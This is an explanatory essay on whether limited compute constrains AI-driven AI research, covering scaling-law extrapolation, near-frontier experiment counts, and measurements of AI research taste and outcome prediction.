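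The argument depends on whether developers can keep shortening training. Each training step depends on the one before it. Reducing the number of steps therefore shortens the run, but reducing the work in each step does so only as long as many GPUs can still share that work efficiently. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if training can't run sufficiently in parallel.

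If even a small part of each training run couldn't be shortened, runs would eventually stop getting much faster. Forethought calculates that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If six days of every run are fixed and only the rest shrinks by a quarter each time, the first ten runs take 264 days instead of 226. The next ten take 71 days instead of 13, and every ten after that take at least 60. New generations would then arrive at a nearly constant rate, though each could still be a bigger improvement than the last.

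Some improvements don't require retraining a model from scratch. Srikanth and colleagues' system improved a research agent without changing its language model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, usually takes much less time than the original training. Companies can also keep looking for better methods while a model trains, but that model won't include most of what they find.

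## What small experiments teach about large models

A company that needs three months to train a leading model compares methods by testing them on much smaller models and predicting how they would do at full size. Training a full-size model with each method would take too long. The company can test more ideas on the same budget if smaller models are enough for a reliable prediction.

### The scaling ladder

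Developers train a series of models of increasing size with the same method, which is called a scaling ladder. They plot each model's final loss against the computing power it used, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). They then fit a curve, known as a scaling law, and extend it to the size they plan to train. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

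Here L(C) is the loss after training with C operations, and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets its steepness. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute removes 21% of the loss above the floor.

The smallest models take very little compute to train. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, a model twice as large takes four times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

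Small models are sensitive to their training settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on larger models. With 4 random combinations of settings per size, no curve was visible; 64 gave a rough curve, and only 256 gave an accurate one. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one good combination, a researcher would need 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The 37 small runs still take far less compute, since each large run uses as much as 1,024 small ones.

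Tuning also has diminishing returns. In the model that Lourie and colleagues use, halving the remaining error takes four times as many runs if the settings act like four independent settings, but only 1.4 times as many if they act like one. The effective number of settings falls towards one as models grow.

### How far a forecast can reach

Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights before training it on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the large run, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes a smaller model in the same series.

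Forecasts get worse the further they extend beyond the test runs, because any error in the slope accumulates. Suppose the true α is 0.093, but the fitted curve has an α of 0.098 and matches the largest test run exactly. The predicted excess loss is then 1.1% too low at ten times that run's compute, 3.4% too low at a thousand times and 6.7% too low at a million times. Because the curve is shallow, lowering the excess loss by 3.4% would normally take 45% more compute, so an error of that size could hide a very useful improvement or make a useless change look helpful.

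The floor is even harder to estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to several separate samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors differed widely, and a forecast far enough beyond the data depends mostly on the floor.

An accurate forecast of loss also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ FLOPs, benchmark scores stay near chance even as the model assigns steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. Its team therefore predicts those probabilities first, then converts them into scores using data from other models.

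### When the curves cross

A method whose loss falls more slowly as compute grows can be ahead in small tests and behind in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted loss curves for two kinds of language model, the Transformer and the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Both curves had a floor of 1.9. The loss above that floor was 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is training compute in FLOPs. Setting the two equal gives C^0.026 = 86.2/39.7, so the curves cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOPs, with the LSTM ahead below that point and the Transformer ahead above it.

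This table is calculated from the two fits. The last column gives the LSTM's compute divided by the compute a Transformer would need to reach the same loss.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute saved by the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 8.13 | 8.50 | 0.5× |
| 10¹³ | 7.24 | 7.23 | 1× |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7× |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.37 | 49× |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340× |

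The LSTM's lead in the first row is extrapolated from fits that start at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. No laboratory would run a test at 10¹² FLOPs, which a modern GPU does in a fraction of a second. But if two curves crossed at 10¹⁹ FLOPs instead, the method that is better at large scale would do worse in every smaller experiment. A series of experiments at increasing sizes could still identify it, because the gap between the two methods would shrink from one size to the next.

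### Muon's move to very large models

Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, transferred successfully to larger models, though it needed two changes, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Developers added weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights a little during training, and adjusted the size of the updates to different weights. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 was later trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, and that DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon.

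The size of an optimiser's gain transferred less well from small models to large ones. Supporters claim that Muon needs about half the compute of AdamW, the standard optimiser. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many such claims rest on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Optimisers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Muon also lost its lead over two similar optimisers when training used at least eight times the standard amount of data.

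Other comparisons are more favourable to Muon. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) recommends it as a replacement for AdamW at industrial scale, because it makes better use of data when each training step processes a large batch. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on small language and image models when the amount of data was equal. When training time was equal, however, AdamW was ahead on the language models, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the time. The implementation may be at fault, since Wen and colleagues cite versions that add less than 10% to the time each step takes.

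The very large models show that Muon works at that scale, but they can't show how much compute Muon saved without an equally large AdamW run for comparison.

### Gains that depend on scale

Muon's advantage seems to shrink as models grow, while the Transformer's grows. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most measured software progress in pretraining came from a few changes whose advantage grows with scale. They wanted to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less training compute than models in 2012 to reach the same performance.

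The researchers first removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the improvements reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for changes the researchers did not test, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

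Further experiments with LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million weights measured how the gains changed with scale. A modern Transformer and one with 2017-style components had nearly the same slope, so the improvements between them give a roughly constant saving. The LSTM's slope was clearly flatter.

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake made with small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models instead of more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used the Chinchilla model to show that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 at the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted for two years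 because it did little harm until models became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

Extrapolated to the 2023 scale, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total reduction, measured logarithmically.

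The total is very uncertain, because it comes from extending the curves roughly 100,000 times beyond the largest runs. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction would move the total to 485 or 35,860. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930. The tuning was also light by the standards of Lourie and colleagues, with eight learning rates per size, and the LSTM might scale better with more tuning. But the same two changes account for most of the gain under every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

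### Replies to Gundlach and colleagues

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that estimates of how much algorithmic gains depend on scale may be too low, because they assume a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two studies measured this saving across scales and found that it grows. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰, a disagreement too large to settle the size of the effect.

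*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept building larger models. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for and found other methods. Compute grew throughout the past decade, so the history of that period can't rule this out.

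Training data is the main omission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data may account for most software progress. For example, the small model nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 6 in that reduction to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to faster code. These are rough guesses, but the last three imply a hundredfold software gain over seven years with no increase in scale.

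### Counting near-frontier experiments

If some methods reveal their value only at large scale, the number of large experiments matters more than the total amount of compute. A near-frontier experiment uses a fixed, substantial fraction of the compute of the largest current training run. If that fraction is 1%, a company can afford:

number of near-frontier experiments = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of the largest run

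The number of largest-size runs that a company's total compute can cover may fall even while that total grows quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5, so total compute has grown by about 3.75. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4 a year. The table applies these rates to an imaginary company whose total compute starts at three times that of its largest run.

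| Year | Total compute | Largest run | Near-frontier experiments | Experiments of the year-0 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 281 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 158 | 64 | 247 | 15,820 |
| 5 | 2,225 | 1,024 | 217 | 222,500 |

The growth rates are rounded figures for the whole industry, so the decline from 300 to 217 is well within their error. The safer conclusion is that the number of experiments stays roughly flat while total compute grows more than 700-fold. A company that also uses its compute to run products for customers can run fewer experiments.

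More efficient software doesn't raise the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out that it makes experiments and the largest run more productive in the same proportion. They include a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the largest run's compute is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Their estimates of how well labour can replace compute depend heavily on whether they measure raw compute or the number of near-frontier experiments.

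### Can many small runs replace a few large ones?

Lourie and colleagues tested this on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which took the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. The original design put them after each main step of the calculation, and modern designs put them before. They trained both versions with 4, 34 and 134 million weights, and the results favoured the modern design. By their figures, the whole experiment took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs with a billion weights.

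Lourie and colleagues knew the right choice in advance, but they could not determine it from the curves alone. The modern design stayed ahead when both curves shared a floor, but when each had its own, the older design eventually overtook it at sizes beyond those tested. They preferred the modern design partly because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

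Some problems appear only in large runs. The Marin team trained a model with 32 billion weights using a recipe from one with 8 billion. Most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the method during the run. A forecast based on smooth curves would not have predicted the instability.

Larger experiments can also be more informative. Forethought points out that a method whose advantage grows with scale is easier to notice in larger runs, so finding it takes less research taste. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. If a method's gain doubles at larger scale, confirming it there also takes only a quarter as many runs, though each run uses more compute.

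Genewein and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency improved steadily over the past decade, by a factor of about 3 each year. If only near-frontier experiments mattered, this should have been difficult, because their number stayed flat. Small experiments may have produced much of the improvement, or a growing number of researchers may have made up for the lack of large experiments. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from running older methods at larger scale and required few new discoveries.

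More intelligent researchers could extrapolate further from small experiments. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues largely settled the normalisation question by mathematically analysing how training begins, without a very large model. Theory of this kind can replace expensive runs, but better statistics can't if the small runs contain almost no information about the floor.

### Which work needs scale most

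Pretraining research most needs large experiments when testing changes to a model's basic design, because the value of such changes may grow or shrink by a large factor between the test and the final run. Ladders work well for minor changes whose effect stays constant across scales. They work less well for choosing data. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds only if the training data stays the same. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering out poor data helped small models, but with enough compute, using all the data worked best.

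Post-training, which adjusts a pretrained model, usually needs a capable model more than a huge training run. In reinforcement learning, the model must sometimes succeed before training has anything to reward. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that solves it once in twenty has a 96% chance. A small model may therefore learn almost nothing from a method that works well on a large one. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, but knows of no study that measures the effect as clearly as studies of pretraining do.

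Agent scaffolding needs the least training compute, because developers can test a change directly on the finished model that will use it. They still need compute to run the model and any experiments the agent starts, but they don't have to extrapolate from a smaller model. The results may not carry over to the next model, which might not need some of the scaffolding or might be able to use tools that its predecessor could not.

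## Choosing which experiment to run

Small experiments let a team test more ideas with the same compute, but the team still has more ideas than it can test. Its progress therefore also depends on research taste, the skill of picking experiments worth running. If one researcher finds an improvement in 5% of runs and another in 10%, the first needs 20 runs per improvement on average and the second needs 10. The second makes the same progress with half the compute, so doubling the success rate through better taste is like doubling the compute available for experiments.

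Better taste also saves time, even when each experiment depends on the last and extra GPUs can't speed up the work. A researcher who needs half as many experiments finishes in half the time.

### How researchers build up taste

Sourbut treats taste as a stock, like capital. Researchers build it up by seeing how experiments turn out, whether they run them or read about them. What they learn applies only to similar problems. The stock also loses value as people forget and as the field moves to models that behave differently from the ones they learned on.

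Suppose a team's experiments add 10 units of useful judgement a year, and 20% of its accumulated judgement goes out of date each year. The total levels off at 50 units, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. A team that learned twice as much from each experiment would level off at 100. But if automation made the field move twice as fast without allowing more experiments per year, 40% would go out of date each year, and the first team would fall to 25 units.

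On this account, an AI system can't improve its taste in experiments much just by being smarter. It needs to learn from more experiments or learn more from each one. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give it a one-time improvement, but that knowledge would also go out of date.

Sourbut also expects quickly diminishing returns from thinking longer about which experiment to run, though his argument is informed opinion rather than measurement. If thinking meant generating random proposals and keeping the best, its returns would be as weak as those of any search that keeps the best of many draws. He acknowledges that people also refine their earlier proposals, which can work better.

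### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, is a simulation that forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards. It calculates research effort as taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Compute has diminishing returns in the simulation, so doubling it raises throughput by at most a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.57, while doubling taste always doubles research effort.

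The simulation assumes that the logarithm of human taste follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. This gives the formula:

taste = 3.7^(standard deviations above the median ÷ 3.1)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI system's position on this scale rises with the logarithm of its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The simulation uses the same formula to convert that position into taste, even for systems far beyond the best human.

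| Standard deviations above the median | Taste |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 51 |

The last rows come from the formula alone. The simulation also sets an upper limit on taste, so growth slows as AI approaches that limit. The simulation's developers consider the exponential formula a good approximation around the human range.

Their evidence for the shape of the curve within that range is a survey with twelve responses. They used the answers to compare the gain in taste per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researcher with the gain from the median to the top. The formula predicts a ratio of 1. The median answer gave 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. Both are close to the prediction, but opinions about human researchers give no information about taste beyond the human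 range.

AI systems in the simulation replace the researchers they outperform, and a company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. It therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

### How much the forecasts depend on taste

The developers call a feedback loop a "taste-only singularity" if better taste alone, without more compute or better coding, makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the Jones equation, this happens if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. It happened in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. With median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

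In the same team's previous forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. Most of the change came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The team had no direct measurements of taste, so it based the estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. This estimate strongly affects the forecast time from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything). The 3.7 ratio also affects that time.

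### Beyond the human range

According to the formula, research choices nine standard deviations above the median would be roughly fifty times as valuable as the median researcher's. Nobody knows whether choices that good are possible. If research taste followed a bell curve across all eight billion people alive, the best person would be only a little over six standard deviations above the median. The gain from choosing well is also limited by how often ideas work. If one idea in ten works, even perfect foresight makes experiments only ten times as productive.

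Sourbut's account suggests another problem with the simulation, in which taste rises with effective compute no matter how few experiments the AI has learned from. If taste goes out of date as the field changes, rapid progress would make some of the judgement that produced it obsolete.

An opposing criticism is that an average probably understates the influence of the best researchers, who set directions for everyone else. AI could also exceed the human level, since it can read far more papers and experimental results than any person can.

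### Measuring taste by results

Direct measurements of AI taste began in 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested human and AI researchers on eight research problems, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each researcher had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and could only describe experiments in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the test measured the choice of experiments and not coding skill. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

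If a model needs 20 GPU-hours to reach the score that the expert reached after 40, its compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before then.

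Final scores relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Diminishing returns within a run could explain the difference. If the expert's last twenty hours bring only a small gain, a model that is slightly better throughout can match the expert's final score many hours earlier. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean the results are 2.3 times as good.

The experts were still better at recognising noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new random seed.

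Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in any of the human ones. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether AI or humans would be better at inventing methods.

Real research often lacks a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who could see their scores. But even with the scoring method hidden, the model was given the problem to work on and needed only one GPU.

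Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into a later version of the AI Futures Model. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on their small problems. The extrapolation also relies heavily on the untested part of the curve. Under the simulation's formula, doubling every three months for a year adds 6.6 standard deviations, about twice the distance from the median researcher to the top one.

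### Measuring taste by agreement with people

Some research questions have no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers rated them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair was chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

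Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

The human figure of 77% applies only to clear cases after a discussion, and the models had no discussion. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In replies about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepts that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

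The models also had biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the questions that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

The larger problem is that nobody ran the proposed experiments. Answers count as correct only if they match the researchers' opinion, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

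TastyBench, an early project from 2025, used citations as the standard instead. Its team ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. The team gave models short descriptions of pairs of papers and had them predict which paper would rank higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

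TastyBench had no human baseline, so its results don't show that the models were worse than people. Citations also depend on fame, timing and fashion, which a short description of a method doesn't reveal.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the human work but matched its concrete approaches much less closely. This comparison also scores proposals by their resemblance to human work, so a good idea that nobody published counts as a miss.

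### Choosing the next step in real work

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers at 129 points in real coding sessions from early 2026. At each point, a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour that delayed the work. Each model received only the part of the session before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the human's.

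Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement overall. Even a mediocre researcher might often improve on a known mistake. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, since all the models faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and a judge from the same family of models may favour answers that resemble its own.

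### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement between TasteVal and TASTE arises because only TasteVal gives models feedback. A model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a proposal once, from a short text, without seeing any result. Models that search persistently and respond well to results will therefore do much better on TasteVal than on TASTE, even if their first guesses are no better than a person's.

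The tests also cover different decisions. TasteVal supplies the problem and measures how well a researcher works on it, while TASTE is partly about whether a problem is worth working on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

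The evidence that AI matches experts is therefore strongest for well-defined problems with quick feedback. *TASTE* describes it as uncertain whether taste on such problems will carry over to problems where success is hard to check. Most models scored near chance on the 92 pairs, which suggests that it had not carried over far by August 2026, though a test this small could miss a modest improvement.

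### Predicting results before running experiments

An experiment with a predictable result has an expected information gain close to zero. A model that predicts results well can skip those experiments and use the compute for ones with less certain results.

According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models such as o3 did no better than guessing at predicting which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Training improved predictions in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where small models trained on past leaderboard results did as well as leading models or better. That work covers only language-processing research and doesn't test whether the forecasts lead researchers to better ideas.

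Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own test, given the earlier results from the same run. The newest models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that random variation between runs allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030. Prediction has improved much more gradually than the compute multiplier, so better prediction probably explains only part of the recent gain in taste.

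Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a log of past experiments improves predictions. They collected 2,653 experiments, totalling about 172,000 GPU-hours, from nine research settings. Claude Opus 5 read a description of the setting and a proposed change, then predicted the gain, with or without records of earlier experiments in that setting. In this table, a rank correlation of 1 means the model put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

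| Setting | GPU-hours per experiment | Records supplied | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics to a small model | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

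Records helped much more than extra reasoning. In the first setting, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort level raised it to 0.89. With records, the weakest of thirteen models did better than the strongest did without them. This supports Sourbut's view that taste comes mainly from experience.

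It also supports his view that taste generalises only to a limited extent. When the records came from other pretraining settings, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, a much smaller improvement, although all the settings involved similar small models.

Better predictions led to somewhat better research. In a simulated search with 24 experiments, 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and 244 from other settings raised it by 11.6%. Collecting that many records would take about ten times as many experiments as the search itself, so it would make no sense to do this for one search. But a large AI company already has such records and could use them in many searches.

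### Training a model on a company's experiments

Wang and colleagues put the records into the model's prompt and leave training to future work. A company could train a model on its entire log. Each training example would contain the starting script, the proposed change, the budget and whatever results were known at the time, and the model would learn to predict the outcome. The company should hold out its most recent experiments for testing, because a random sample would include near-copies of experiments in the training data. The model could then rank new proposals, and the team would add the results of those it ran to the log.

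Such a model could fail when the starting point changes. The nanochat setting already used the Muon optimiser. A simple statistical method looked up similar changes elsewhere and predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the loss by 0.018 bits per byte, but the variant made the loss 0.036 worse. Opus 5 predicted the damage almost exactly without any records, so a model that understands the script can avoid this mistake. But records from other settings made even Opus 5's choices slightly worse in the Marin setting.

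Data is also scarcest where predictions would save the most compute. The reinforcement-learning experiments in the table used more than twenty times as much compute as the pretraining ones, and the model had only 34 records to learn from. Near-frontier experiments are rarer still. A model trained mostly on small runs would face the same problem as a scaling law whose curves cross beyond the range of the data, because the method that does better in small runs may do worse in large ones.

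A log of past experiments leaves out ideas that nobody tried and often failures that nobody recorded. These gaps can grow once a model chooses which experiments to run. If it wrongly ranks a kind of idea low, the team won't get the results that would correct it unless they use some compute to test low-ranked proposals. The proposals it ranks highest will also do worse than predicted on average, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors those that are too high.

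Results are hardest to predict for new kinds of ideas. A log of experiments on LSTMs would have contained little evidence about the Transformer. If a team ran only the experiments with the highest predicted gains, it could keep making reliable small improvements and never test the unfamiliar idea that would have taught it the most.

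## Whether human researchers are near the limit of what experiments can teach

The ceiling claim is that human researchers already learn nearly everything that can be learned from their experiments. How close they are to the ceiling depends on how much less experiment compute the best possible researcher would need to make the same progress, starting with the same knowledge and computers as today's human teams. If the saving is a factor of 1.5, people are close to the ceiling, and a far more intelligent system would gain little on the same hardware. If it is a factor of 100, software could improve very quickly without new chips.

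Each result carries a limited number of bits, so there is some limit to what an experiment can teach. The dispute is about how far below that limit human researchers are. The ideal researcher could save compute by choosing better experiments, learning more from each result or replacing experiments with reasoning, and modest savings would multiply. If better choices halved the number of experiments, learning more from each result removed a third of the rest, and reasoning replaced half of what remained, the same progress would take a sixth of the compute.

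### The most that perfect selection could save

Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept about 20 of the 700 changes it tried. If it had known in advance which changes would work, it would have tested only those 20, reducing the number of experiments by a factor of about 35 (700 ÷ 20). If a share p of ideas works and every test uses the same amount of compute, perfect selection reduces the compute needed by at most a factor of 1/p.

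A realistic judge would save far fewer experiments. Suppose it rejects 80% of the bad changes before the agent runs them, but also 10% of the good ones. The agent then runs 136 bad changes and 18 good ones, or 8.6 runs per success instead of 35, about a fourfold reduction. Language models may not be even that good. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance, which is a much weaker skill.

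The saving shrinks further because a team can't know that its judge is perfect, so it still has to confirm each success. Suppose each change takes one run to screen and each success takes seven more to confirm. The original search then takes 700 + 20 × 7 = 840 runs, while the search with a perfect judge takes 20 × 8 = 160. This reduces the saving from a factor of 35 to about 5.

The factor of 35 is also uncertain, because some of the 20 successes were probably noise. If only 14 were real, the limit would be a factor of 50.

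The limit applies only to the 700 changes the agent thought of, and the 20 that helped gained about half a percent each. The Muon optimizer alone cut training time in the NanoGPT speedrun by about a fifth. The two training scripts differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but a researcher with ideas that good would need very few of them to beat all 20 of the agent's changes combined.

The gain from better proposals depends on how common very good ideas are. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law. With a power-law tail of exponent 2, the best 1% of ideas are on average 10 times as valuable as the average idea, and the best 0.01% are 100 times as valuable. With an exponential tail, the figures are only 5.6 and 10. Neither tail puts a fixed limit on how valuable ideas can get, but with an exponential tail the value grows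 slowly as ideas get rarer.

### What researchers leave unread

The autoresearch agent used each result to decide whether to keep or discard a change. With 20 successes in 700 tries, these decisions contain at most about 130 bits of information. If ideas typically differ by twice the noise of a single run, each measured loss gives about 1.2 bits of information about an idea's effect, or roughly 800 bits over the whole search. An agent that remembered only its decisions would keep less than a fifth of that information.

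A trained model contains far more data than the log of its training run. The 124 million weights of a speedrun model take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Nearly all of that data reflects the training text and the random starting point rather than how good the training method is. Nobody knows how much of the rest would help a researcher choose the next experiment, so the amount of data is weak evidence that researchers are missing much.

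Failed runs are a more promising place to look for missed information, because a good idea can fail when someone implements it badly. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good, and bugs or wrong settings hide a good idea's benefit 40% of the time. A failed test then lowers the chance that the idea is good only to 9%. The test gives 0.34 bits of information on average, compared with 0.72 for a flawless test. An engineer who could tell from the log which runs were broken would get 0.43 bits on average and would also know which runs to repeat.

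This kind of waste may have delayed important discoveries. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) that researchers could probably have used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning in mathematics years before anyone made this work well. He thinks bugs, training settings and other details held them up, and that more compute later helped partly because it makes up for such mistakes. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts this because many researchers were already trying to solve reasoning in 2022 and succeeded only after compute had grown enormously. Nobody has rerun that history with better engineers, so Greenblatt's account remains a plausible guess.

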